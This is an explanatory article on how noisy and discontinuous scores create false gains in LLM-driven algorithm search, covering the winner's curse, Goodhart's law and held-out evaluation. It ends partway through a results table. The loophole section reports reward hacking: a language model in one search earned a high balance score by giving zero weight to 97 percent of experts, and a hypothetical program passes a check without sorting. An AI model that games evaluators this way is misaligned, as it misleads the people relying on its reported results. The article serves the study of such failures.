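# Metric design for automated algorithm search: how noisy and discontinuous scores produce false gains

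## How automated algorithm search works and what its score does

In automated algorithm search, a program writes many versions of an algorithm, runs and scores each one, and builds on the versions with the highest scores. In recent systems, a large language model writes the versions. The best known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which Google has used on its own infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a scheduling rule, found by the search, that recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

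The search keeps whatever scores highest, so its results depend on the score. A high score can come from a better algorithm, but it can also come from a lucky measurement, a result that barely passed a cut-off, or a program that bypasses the task. A rise in score without a matching rise in real merit is a *false gain*.

### The loop

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) apply the method to research on computer systems. They call this AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS) and divide it into five components. The *prompt generator* writes a prompt containing the problem, the relevant code and some earlier attempts. The *solution generator* sends the prompt to one or more language models and gets back a new program or an edit of an old one. Each program, prompt or configuration produced this way is a *candidate*. The *evaluator* runs the candidate on a predefined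 set of workloads and returns its *score*. *Storage* keeps the candidates, their outputs and their scores, and the *solution selector* picks some candidates to include in the next prompt. The cycle repeats until a candidate satisfies the researcher or the budget runs out.

Four frameworks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's own system, which keeps a database of programs and feeds promising ones back to a group of Gemini models.
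- OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve's pipeline that runs the full evaluation on every candidate.
- GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built to improve prompts, tries each candidate on a small batch of tasks first and runs the larger evaluation only if the candidate beats its parent there.
- ShinkaEvolve, by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), draws parents by a lottery weighted towards programs with high scores and few offspring.

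In the Berkeley comparison, ShinkaEvolve also had a *gate*, which OpenEvolve lacked. A gate is a pass-or-fail check that a candidate must clear before its performance counts. ShinkaEvolve's gate allowed only correct programs to become parents.

Cheng and colleagues tried the three open-source frameworks on ten systems tasks, including cloud scheduling, database transactions and network congestion, with each run capped at 100 iterations. According to their summary, each task took one to eight hours and cost at most 15 to 30 dollars. That time excludes the few hours to few days people spent specifying the problem and building the evaluator. Commercial runs can be much larger. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports 200 iterations for a demand forecast at the retailer Coolblue and nearly 6,000 candidates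 over three weeks at the payments company Klarna.

The Berkeley team's most striking success concerns a type of language model called a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks ("experts") spread over many processors, and some experts get far more traffic than others. A load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which processor holds each copy, and it has to decide again whenever the traffic shifts. The open-source version from the company DeepSeek took 693 milliseconds to do this. An unpublished version from a leading AI laboratory took 19.5 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The search found a program that took 1.51 milliseconds, again with the same balance, which makes it about 13 times faster than the laboratory's version. It replaced a slow loop with operations on whole arrays and dealt the experts out to the processors in a zigzag.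 (The case study credits ShinkaEvolve, the paper's introduction credits OpenEvolve, and one summary list gives the improvement as fivefold. The millisecond figures support thirteen.)

The 13-fold speedup is very likely real, since timing jitter does not produce a difference that large and the reason for it is clear from the code. The evidence for equal balance is weaker because it comes from a 168-line simulator and a trace built from two datasets. Most improvements that a search reports are far smaller, and for those, how the score is calculated starts to matter.

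### What is in a score

Google supplies AlphaEvolve's models, program database and prompts, but the customer writes the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells customers to produce a single number, by code and with no human judgment, that rises whenever the solution gets better. For the load balancer the number was the plain average of a balance term and a speed term. Real scores meet Google's requirement only approximately, and it helps to write the shortfall out:

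$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{systematic error} + \text{noise}$$

*True quality* is the average performance a candidate would show over all the runs and workloads its user cares about. Nobody observes it directly. *Noise* is variation in the score that does not reflect true quality. It comes from timing, random seeds or the choice of test cases, and averaging over enough new runs and cases removes it. *Systematic error* is the error that would remain after this averaging, because the evaluator measures something slightly different from what the user wants.

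If an evaluator uses the same twenty test cases every time, rerunning a candidate can return exactly the same score, which makes the error look systematic. The error still counts as noise, because a different twenty cases would have given another score. Google's guide also recommends that the same candidate always get the same score. That is sensible advice for steering a search, but a candidate can still score well on every run because the fixed cases happen to favor it.

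Systematic error usually enters because measuring the quantity of interest directly takes too long. Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, describe the case of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. To test one new rule for managing its memory buffer, the evaluator would have to recompile the database (3 minutes), load a standard benchmark (30 minutes) and run it (another 30 minutes). Hundreds of iterations would take weeks. Researchers therefore use a *proxy*, a faster or steadier substitute measurement, such as a simulator or a cost formula. The proxy can fail to match how the whole system performs.

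A benchmark can itself be skewed. *Centre bias* is an example from numerical optimisation, where the task is to find the lowest point of a function inside a box. If the lowest point of most test functions is near the middle of the box, an optimiser that drifts to the middle will score well even if it is bad at searching. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (2026) tests for this in algorithms that a language model wrote, with 200 candidates per run. It shifts the functions to check whether an algorithm's results depend on where the lowest point is, which more runs on the unshifted functions would not reveal.

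What a search acts on is a comparison, though, and not a score taken alone. It sets the candidate against the *incumbent*, the best-scoring candidate so far, which a new one must beat. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \text{difference in systematic error} + \text{difference in noise}$$

Subtracting one score from another removes much of the systematic error. If the timer adds two milliseconds of start-up to every program, both scores include it and the difference is unaffected. Systematic error does harm when it favours some candidates over others, as centre bias does. Noise mostly does not cancel, except to the extent that both programs ran under the same conditions.

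### Luck, edges and loopholes

False gains come from three places, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest cause of false gains is *luck*. Suppose two programs both take 100 milliseconds on average, but single timings vary by a few milliseconds. If one run of the newer program happens to take 96, the evaluator records a 4 percent improvement even though the true gain is zero. Averaging enough repeated timings would bring the figure back to about 100.

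An *edge*, or discontinuity, is a place where a tiny change in behaviour makes the score jump. Suppose a job has a deadline of 60 minutes, and a scheduling policy earns its full cost saving if the job finishes in time and nothing if it does not. A policy that finishes one second late scores zero, and an edit that trims two seconds earns it the full saving. The deadline may be legitimate. In the Berkeley team's cloud-scheduling task, a policy is valid only if it meets every deadline, and users presumably want that. But a policy that finishes within a few seconds of the deadline, sometimes early and sometimes late, will miss it in about half of all runs. Its true quality is therefore about half the saving, but a single passing run credits it with the full amount, so the edge magnifies noise that would otherwise be too small to matter.

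A *loophole* lets a candidate score well without doing the work, and using one is called *reward hacking*. For example, suppose an evaluator times a sorting program but checks only that the output has the right number of items. A program that returns the list unchanged passes the check and runs faster than any program that actually sorts. This happened in the search for the load balancer, where the language model at one point reached a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help against a loophole, because the advantage is systematic error rather than noise, and the program that skips the sorting will be just as fast on every run.

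### Why a search is worse than a single experiment

An engineer who tests one idea faces the same problems, but only once. If the new program is no better than the old one and the noise follows a bell curve, the chance that its score is two or more standard deviations above its true quality is about 2 percent. If a search tests 100 such programs with independent noise, the chance that at least one scores that far above its true quality is about 90 percent, and that program then becomes the incumbent.

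Among equally good candidates the search is in fact selecting for error and nothing else. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the point with bidders for an item that is worth the same to each of them. If the bidders share whatever bias they have, the highest bid and the largest error are the same event. Among ten bidders, one who knows the exact value wins only when the other nine all guess low, about one time in five hundred. The same arithmetic covers ten equally good programs of which one has a noise-free score: the accurately measured program almost never wins. (How far the winner's score overshoots is the subject of the next section.)

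Candidates in a real search differ in quality, and if large improvements were common, they would outweigh the noise. How common they are depends on the task. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 extra items not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence starting instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the incumbent, and the average rewrite made things worse. When real improvements are this rare, noise has many chances to make a bad candidate look good. The instructions in this experiment were short and the models small, so the percentages may not carry over to a search over programs with a strong model. But most candidates in such a search probably also fail to improve on the incumbent,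 at least late in a run, when the easy improvements are gone.

The bookkeeping makes matters worse. Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, write the loop out formally, and in their notation the best score after $t$ steps is

$$s_t^* = \max_{i \le t} s_i$$

which is the largest score seen so far. A maximum of this kind can rise or stay level but never fall. Plot it for a search that is making no progress whatever, on a noisy evaluator, and the curve will still climb. The error also spreads, because earlier candidates and their scores go into later prompts. A program that got lucky in round 5 can be the parent of the programs in round 6, and the language model sees it as an example of what works.

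Search is also good at finding jumps and loopholes in the score. If the score jumps at a deadline, some of the hundreds of variants will just meet it, and those will survive. Search can also keep a sorting program that does not sort, which a human engineer would be unlikely to submit, if the evaluator scores it highly. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) notes that "AlphaEvolve optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", meaning the evaluator. A candidate that exploits a loophole is likely to become a parent because of its high score, and its descendants inherit the trick.

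Usually, no one is watching the search. Cheng and colleagues point out in their database paper that a researcher could spend hours evaluating one of their own designs, whereas a model now produces hundreds of candidates in minutes, with no person in the loop to interpret the results. A person who saw a sorting program finish instantly, for example, would look for the bug.

A graduate student who tries a hundred variants and writes up the best one has the same problem. Automated search tries more variants, and people look at each one less.

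### The selection set and the held-out set

The usual protection is to split the test cases into a *selection set*, whose results determine which candidates survive, and a *held-out set*, which nobody uses to choose or guide candidates. A held-out set stops being held out once its results influence a choice.

Hu and Tang define a candidate's *inflation* as its score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out set, and the *overstatement* of a gain as the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set. Suppose a starting program scores 70 on the selection set and 69 on the held-out set, and the final program scores 86 and 75. The reported gain is 16 points, but the held-out gain is 6, so the overstatement is 10 points, which equals the rise in inflation from 1 point to 11.

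Published searches vary in how strictly they separate the two sets. When Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on ten programming contests, they used the public test cases to guide the search for 50 generations, then submitted the best program to the contests' private cases. Their reported average improvement of about 2.3 percent over the starting programs is therefore a held-out score. In the cloud-scheduling task, Cheng and colleagues gave GEPA a 30 percent sample of the traces, then reported an average cost saving 6 percent above the best published policy on the full set. If the full set includes the sampled traces, as the wording suggests, close to a third of the cases behind that 6 percent were also used in choosing the winner.

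## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

The best of several noisy scores tends to exceed the true quality of the candidate that earned it, even if each score is right on average. This is called the *winner's curse*. Its size depends on how many candidates the search tries, how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates differ in true quality.

### Equally good candidates

Suppose a search tries $K$ programs that are all exactly as good as the incumbent, so there is no improvement to find. Each score is the true quality plus independent noise. The noise is normally distributed (a bell curve) with standard deviation $e$, so about two thirds of the scores fall within $e$ of the true quality. As with the equally placed bidders earlier, the winner is the program with the largest error.

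To find how large that is, measure the noise in units of $e$. A single draw falls below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$, the cumulative normal distribution. All $K$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^K$, which is therefore also the probability that the largest one does. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging $x$ over that density gives its expected value:

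$$m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, K\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{K-1}\, dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. The winner's score exceeds its true quality by $e \, m_K$ on average. The integral has no simple closed form, but Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, tabulates it up to $K = 200$, and Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives a few lines of Python that handle larger numbers. (Cook computes the expected distance from the smallest draw to the largest, which by symmetry is twice $m_K$.)

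| Equally good candidates ($K$) | Expected maximum ($m_K$) | Upper bound $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ | Apparent gain with 2% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 6.5% |

In the bottom row, a search times each of 1,000 programs once, and single timings vary with a standard deviation of 2 percent. None of the programs is faster than the incumbent, yet the best timing shows a speedup of about 6.5 percent. Nine in ten such searches would show a best speedup between 5.5 and 7.8 percent. A worthwhile improvement, such as the 0.7 percent from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, can be a ninth the size of this false speedup.

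The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates and in direct proportion to the noise. In the example, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds 1.5 points, while halving the noise would cut the false gain in the bottom row by 3.2 points.

The figure often quoted for the size of the effect, $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, is an upper bound, and the table shows that it is loose for small $K$. But it holds more widely. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which studies a search over the code wrapped around a language model, proves that the winner's expected overestimate is at most $e\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ whatever the candidates' true qualities are, provided extreme noise is no more common than under a normal distribution. This follows because the winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error in the batch. A single run of that search's 48-task score had a noise of 0.023, so with four candidates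 run once each, the winner's score would be too high by at most 0.038 on average.

### The bias comes from choosing

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect for managers who estimate the value of several projects and pick the highest estimate. Such a manager should expect disappointment even with unbiased estimates. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the winner $w$ and the truly best candidate $b$, and write $X$ for a score and $q$ for true quality. Then

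$$X_w - q_w \;\ge\; X_w - q_b \;\ge\; X_b - q_b$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $w$, and the second holds because $w$ has the higher score. The last term is the error of $b$, which averages zero because the identity of $b$ doesn't depend on the scores. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more, even if the noise isn't normal and the errors aren't independent.

Equal candidates are the worst case, because the differences between their scores are then only noise. Smith and Winkler also tried three alternatives whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original results, which came from a faulty simulation and showed the expected disappointment shrinking too quickly with distance. With no separation, the expected disappointment is 0.85 noise standard deviations. At a separation of one standard deviation, the procedure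 picks the truly best alternative 73 percent of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54 (the original figure was 0.22), so a search can usually make the right choice and still report too large a gain. At a separation of two, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Now let the candidates differ. Suppose their true quality varies around its average with standard deviation $s$, also along a bell curve, and the noise is independent of it. Variances add, so the scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and the winner's score leads the average candidate by

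$$\text{measured lead} = \sqrt{s^2+e^2}\; m_K$$

Part of this lead is quality and part is luck. The best prediction of quality from a score is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is just $s^2$, because noise has nothing to do with quality. Hence

$$\text{real lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

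If the true quality of 100 candidates has a standard deviation of $s = 1$ percent and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of $e = 2$ percent, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+4} = 2.24$ percent. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores $2.24 \times 2.51 = 5.6$ percent above the average candidate. On average, only $1/(1+4)$, or one fifth, of that lead is real, so the winner is about 1.1 percent better than the average candidate and the other 4.5 points are luck.

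Noise makes the lead look five times too large. It also makes the search pick a worse program; without noise, the search would have found one 2.5 percent better than average. If the search timed every candidate four times, $e$ would fall to 1 percent and the real share of the measured lead would rise to one half. The measured lead would drop to 3.5 percent, while the real lead would rise to 1.8 percent. A team that compared only the measured leads would conclude that the extra timing had made its search worse.

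Animal breeders have long used this formula as the breeder's equation, $R = h^2 S$, which Hu and Tang trace to Jay Lush's 1937 book on animal breeding. $S$ is how far the selected parents exceed the herd average, $h^2$ is the share of the variation that the animals pass on, and $R$ is how far the offspring exceed the herd average. If the parents weigh 10 kilograms more than the herd average and $h^2$ is 0.3, the offspring will average 3 kilograms more than the herd. In algorithm search, a candidate's second measurement corresponds to the offspring's weight.

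Multiplying each lead by its real share, called *shrinkage*, corrects the estimate. If all candidates have the same noise, shrinkage scales every lead by the same factor, so the choice does not change. With unequal noise, it can reverse the order. Suppose one program leads by 6 percent on a single timing ($e = 2$ percent) and another leads by 3 percent on the average of sixteen timings ($e = 0.5$ percent). With $s = 1$ percent, the expected real lead is 1.2 percent for the first program and 2.4 percent for the second, so the search should keep the second.

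The distributions are hard to obtain, a difficulty Ben-Haim notes for Bayesian corrections in general. We can measure $e$ by running one program repeatedly, but we can't observe $s$ directly. Hu and Tang estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured effects. In the example above, this means subtracting 4 from 5, so a modest error in either number changes the answer a great deal. Their estimates from single runs with small test sets were imprecise.

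### Is this Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it. The one at work here is *regressional Goodhart*, in which selecting on a proxy selects for the goal and also for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Their simplest model is the one above, goal plus normal noise, and they call the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it apparently the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes. These claims are compatible, because Bayesian shrinkage can remove the bias from the estimate but cannot recover the better candidates that the noise hid.

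*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this shouldn't count as Goodhart's law, because the proxy was already an imperfect guide before selection and is no worse a guide at the top. This is largely correct for normal noise. The slope $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ is the same everywhere, so in the worked example one more point of score always corresponds to a fifth of a point more expected quality. Searching harder keeps helping, though with diminishing returns. The objection fails for other kinds of noise, where the slope falls towards zero at the top.

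### Comparing with one incumbent

So far, the lead has been over the average candidate. A search loop reports a gain over the incumbent, which adds two complications.

The incumbent's score is noisy too. If its one timing was 2 percent slow, every candidate in the round looks 2 percent better than it is. An error that all candidates share cannot change which of them wins, as *Decision System Engineering* notes for leaderboards, but it does change the size of the reported gain and can change whether the winner meets the acceptance threshold. If the search measures the incumbent again each round, this error averages zero across rounds.

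Error shared by all candidates also makes the winner's curse smaller than it would be if their errors were independent, because only noise that differs between candidates affects which one wins. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where models rewrote instructions, roughly half the noise variance of a measured gain was specific to the candidate. For four equally good candidates, the expected overestimate would then be about 0.73 standard deviations of the noise in the measured gain, instead of 1.03.

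The other complication is that the average candidate may be worse than the incumbent. Go back to the 100 candidates with $s = 1$ and $e = 2$ percent, and suppose that the average one is 2 percent slower than the incumbent. The winner now shows a gain of $5.6 - 2 = 3.6$ percent over the incumbent. Its real gain is $1.1 - 2$, a loss of 0.9 percent. Hu and Tang derive the measured gain above which a change is worth accepting, for independent noise and looking one round ahead:

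$$\text{threshold} = d \, \frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

where $d$ is how much worse than the incumbent the average proposal is. In the example the threshold is $2 \times 4 = 8$ percent. A rule that accepts any positive gain is optimal only if proposals are neutral on average.

Accepting only changes that appear to be improvements biases the measured gains upward, even with one candidate per round. Suppose the measurement noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $e$, and a change makes a program worse by exactly $e$. Averaged over all measurements, the change's measured effect is unbiased. But the loop accepts the change only when the noise exceeds $e$, which happens about one time in six, and the noise in those cases averages $1.53e$. If $e$ is 2 percent, the accepted change makes the program 2 percent worse but appears to improve it by about 1 percent on average.

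A search loop that repeatedly accepts the best of several noisy scores can make a program steadily worse while its log shows only gains. Suppose every rewrite makes the program 1 percent slower. In each round, the search times four rewrites once each, with 2 percent noise, and compares them with a fresh, precise measurement of the current program. At least one rewrite will look faster in 77 percent of rounds, and the average accepted rewrite will show a gain of 1.6 percent. After 20 rounds, the accepted gains add up to roughly 25 percent, but the program is about 15 percent slower than at the start.

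More search makes this worse. With 16 rewrites per round, the loop accepts one in almost every round. Cutting the noise to 0.5 percent lowers the acceptance rate to 9 percent. Hu and Tang prove the general version for the case where all proposals are equally harmful and each round uses a fresh set of test cases. They liken it to slightly harmful mutations that spread through a population by chance. These conditions are extreme, and loops that reuse one test set behave differently, but the example shows why a series of positive measured gains is not evidence of progress. Timing the final program against the original would reveal the loss.

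### Heavy-tailed noise

Normally distributed noise almost never produces a measurement ten standard deviations off, but real evaluators can. A program may return a cached answer, or the baseline may stall while the evaluator is computing a speedup ratio, and the candidate then appears several times faster than it is. Noise is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

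The shape of the tail determines what an extreme score is evidence of, because it affects how much being one unit better helps a candidate reach that score.

- **Normal noise** with standard deviation 1: to reach a score of 5, a candidate of quality 0 needs an error above 5 and a candidate of quality 1 needs an error above 4. The second is about 110 times as likely. At more extreme scores the ratio is larger still, so the very highest scores point strongly to good candidates.
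- **Exponential noise**: the ratio is the same at every height. Beyond some point, a higher score holds no further information about quality.
- **Power-law noise**, where the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$: to reach a score of 100, the better candidate needs an error above 99 instead of 100, which is only 2 percent more likely. An extreme score is then almost certainly a freak error on an ordinary candidate.

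*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems that make this precise. The paper is mainly about training language models on a learned reward, but these results also apply to selecting every candidate that scores above a threshold. If the noise is heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than quality, the average quality of the selected candidates approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the noise has tails thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without limit.

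*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to algorithm search, in which a program keeps the best-scoring of $N$ candidates and true quality has a maximum. With normal noise, the selected candidate's true quality approaches that maximum as $N$ grows. With Laplace noise, which has exponential tails, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed noise, it returns to the average, so if selection helps at all, there is a best number of candidates, beyond which quality declines.

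The expected real lead rises and then falls in a made-up case where $s = 1$ and $e = 2$ percent as before, but one measurement in 1,000 goes badly wrong and adds 50 to 500 percent to the score. When such an error occurs, the affected candidate wins, though on average it is no better than the rest. The expected real lead peaks at about 1 percent with around 150 candidates. It falls to half a percent with 1,000 candidates and nearly zero with 5,000, while the reported gain reaches hundreds of percent.

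Errors that large would at least make people suspicious. Rare errors of 15 percent would do similar damage but look like real improvements. A short trial can't rule the problem out either. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores stays almost invisible until the number of candidates approaches $1/\delta$. In the made-up case, a search with 100 candidates would include a freak measurement only about one time in ten.

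In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine how well score and quality still correlate among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if further selection becomes useless and *strong* if it becomes harmful. With normal noise, the correlation at the top falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the noise follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation turns negative. For that kind of noise, they suggest a rule of thumb in which a metric with a 0.99 correlation to the goal is safe for picking the top 14 percent, but picking the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. A search that keeps one candidate in a thousand is far more selective than that.

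Heavy-tailed noise also inflates the best score more. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected maximum of $n$ draws grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for normal noise and smaller for heavier tails. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles $\log n$, so at this rate the winner's overestimate grows by a factor of about 1.4 for normal noise and about 4 for $\theta = 1/2$.

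It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two learned reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested learned scoring models on pools of real answers from several fields and found that picking from more candidates made the result worse in only a few cases, all in code generation. That is a little worrying for algorithm search, but those models scored code from its text, and an evaluator that runs the code makes different mistakes.

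### Other ways the normal model fails

The theorems above assume that noise is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice. Bad programs are often erratic. For example, a program with a bug may be slow on most runs and finish suspiciously early on a few. Gui and colleagues prove that if the noise is largest for the worst candidates, even normally distributed noise can make the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates worse than one picked at random, because the erratic programs get the most extreme scores. In one of their simulations where this selection method failed, the score still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83 percent of the time, so good average accuracy doesn't prevent the problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, constructs a case in which errors tend to be larger where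 the goal is smaller, and maximizing the metric minimizes the goal.

True quality doesn't follow a bell curve either. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites did modest harm and a few were catastrophic. Catastrophes raise $s$, and so raise the share of the winner's lead that the formula counts as real, even though they are irrelevant to differences among the leaders. Suppose 99 percent of candidates are identical and 1 percent break and lose 50 points. Then $s$ is about 5 points, and with noise of 2 points the formula counts 86 percent of the winner's lead as real. But the top candidates are all identical, so nearly all of the winner's lead over the average is luck. Hu and Tang found a milder form of this error. The normal model predicted the winner's curse fairly well but overstated how reliable the scores were in the settings with the most extreme effects.

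The number of programs a search has scored is often too high a value for $K$, because the formula applies to independent candidates and a search produces families of near-copies. The right value depends on where the noise comes from. Two programs that do the same thing on every test case share all the noise from the choice of cases, so they count as one candidate for that noise. Their timing noise is still separate, so they count as two for timing.

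## Reusing the same test set round after round

In most of the examples so far, each round had new noise, but a real search usually fixes one selection set at the start and scores every candidate on it. If the incumbent won partly because those cases happened to suit it, it will keep that advantage in every later comparison.

Write $\delta$ for a program's error on the selection set (score minus true quality), so that a measured gain is wrong by $\delta_{\text{candidate}} - \delta_{\text{incumbent}}$. The second term no longer averages zero, as it did with new measurements in every round. It is the same error that helped the incumbent win, so it is usually positive. When the search accepts a candidate, that candidate's error takes the incumbent's place. Over a run with $T$ accepted changes, the errors in the gains therefore add up to

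$$(\delta_1-\delta_0) + (\delta_2-\delta_1) + \dots + (\delta_T-\delta_{T-1}) = \delta_T - \delta_0$$

The middle terms cancel, and the total overstatement is the final program's error minus the starting program's.

Suppose a search tries 1,000 programs, all exactly as good as the starting one, with independent scoring errors of standard deviation $e$. On a fixed test set, it accepts a program only if the score is the highest yet. This happens six or seven times in the run, and the search reports a total gain of about $3.2e$. If it drew new cases for every comparison, each program would have an even chance of beating the incumbent, so the search would accept about 500 programs and log gains totaling more than $500e$. The true gain is zero either way. A fixed set therefore makes a search much steadier, but rescoring on the same cases cannot reveal the error that remains.

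The incumbent's luck can also keep better programs from replacing it. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60 percent got 12 of 16 selection cases right. A candidate with a true accuracy of 66 percent must get at least 13 right to replace it. If the candidate's errors are independent of the incumbent's, the chance of that is about 15 percent. If both programs faced 16 new cases, the candidate would outscore the incumbent about 57 percent of the time. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. Replacement is easier when a candidate inherits the incumbent's lucky answers, as a light edit of the same program often will, so we can't tell from theory alone how much lock-in matters.

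### An experiment with 600 held-out items

Hu and Tang measured the inflation in loops where Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. After some exploratory runs, they wrote down their hypotheses and statistical tests before starting 336 new runs. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer required), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on the selection set. The mistakes came from a separate pool of 256 items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They used another 600 items only for measurement.

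The table gives averages over eight runs per cell, in percentage points. Inflation is that of the final instruction.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

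With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The clearest false gain occurred in the 16-item Banking77 loops, where selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

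The larger set also led to a better instruction on TREC, in 15 of 16 paired runs. On GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and no variant of the loop gained more than 3.1 points there, so better scoring had little room to help. Because the larger set needs sixteen times as many evaluations per round, the TREC result doesn't show that it's better to use a fixed evaluation budget for more test items than for more candidates.

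A one-sentence instruction leaves room for an easy first improvement, which a search on mature code may not have. Hu and Tang therefore also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that an earlier run had already improved. With 16 items, these loops reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, they reported 6.0 and 3.6 points and really gained 4.6 and 2.0. (Half of these runs were an extension, decided on after the first half had given unclear results, so the significance tests here are only exploratory.)

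### Evidence for lock-in

The inflation built up over a run, as the cancelling sum implies it can. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction's own offset averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the second half of the run. But it grew more slowly than it would have if each accepted change had added as much luck as a win on fresh cases. Changes accepted in the first round overstated their gain by 9.1 points, almost exactly what the winner's-curse model for fresh cases predicts. When the incumbent had itself won on the same items, accepted changes overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with the model's prediction of 9.7. This fits the idea that the incumbent's luck reduces its challengers' measured gains.

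It is harder to show that reusing the selection set blocks real improvements. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61 percent in the first round to 1.7 percent in the second half. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50 to 16 percent. But nearly all the late candidates that beat the incumbent on the held-out items did so by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error of that measurement, so many of them may not have been real improvements.

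In a small exploratory experiment on TREC, they also tried to fix this by drawing 64 new selection items every round. The loop accepted 33 changes over three runs, compared with 16 when it reused the same items. A larger share of those changes did harm, and the final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The evidence is weak because there were only three runs and the version with new items had fewer valid candidates per round. But it suggests that lock-in may do more good than harm when most proposals are bad, because a threshold high enough to reject good candidates also rejects bad ones.

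### Two published optimizers

The experimenters wrote the simple loops above themselves. Hu and Tang ran the same check on GEPA and on MIPROv2, which drafts a fixed pool of instructions and then searches among them by Bayesian optimization. Both return the program that scores best on a validation set they reuse throughout, so that set acts as the selection set. The reported gain below is the rise in that validation score, averaged over five runs. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 single-item evaluations.

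| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Held-out, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
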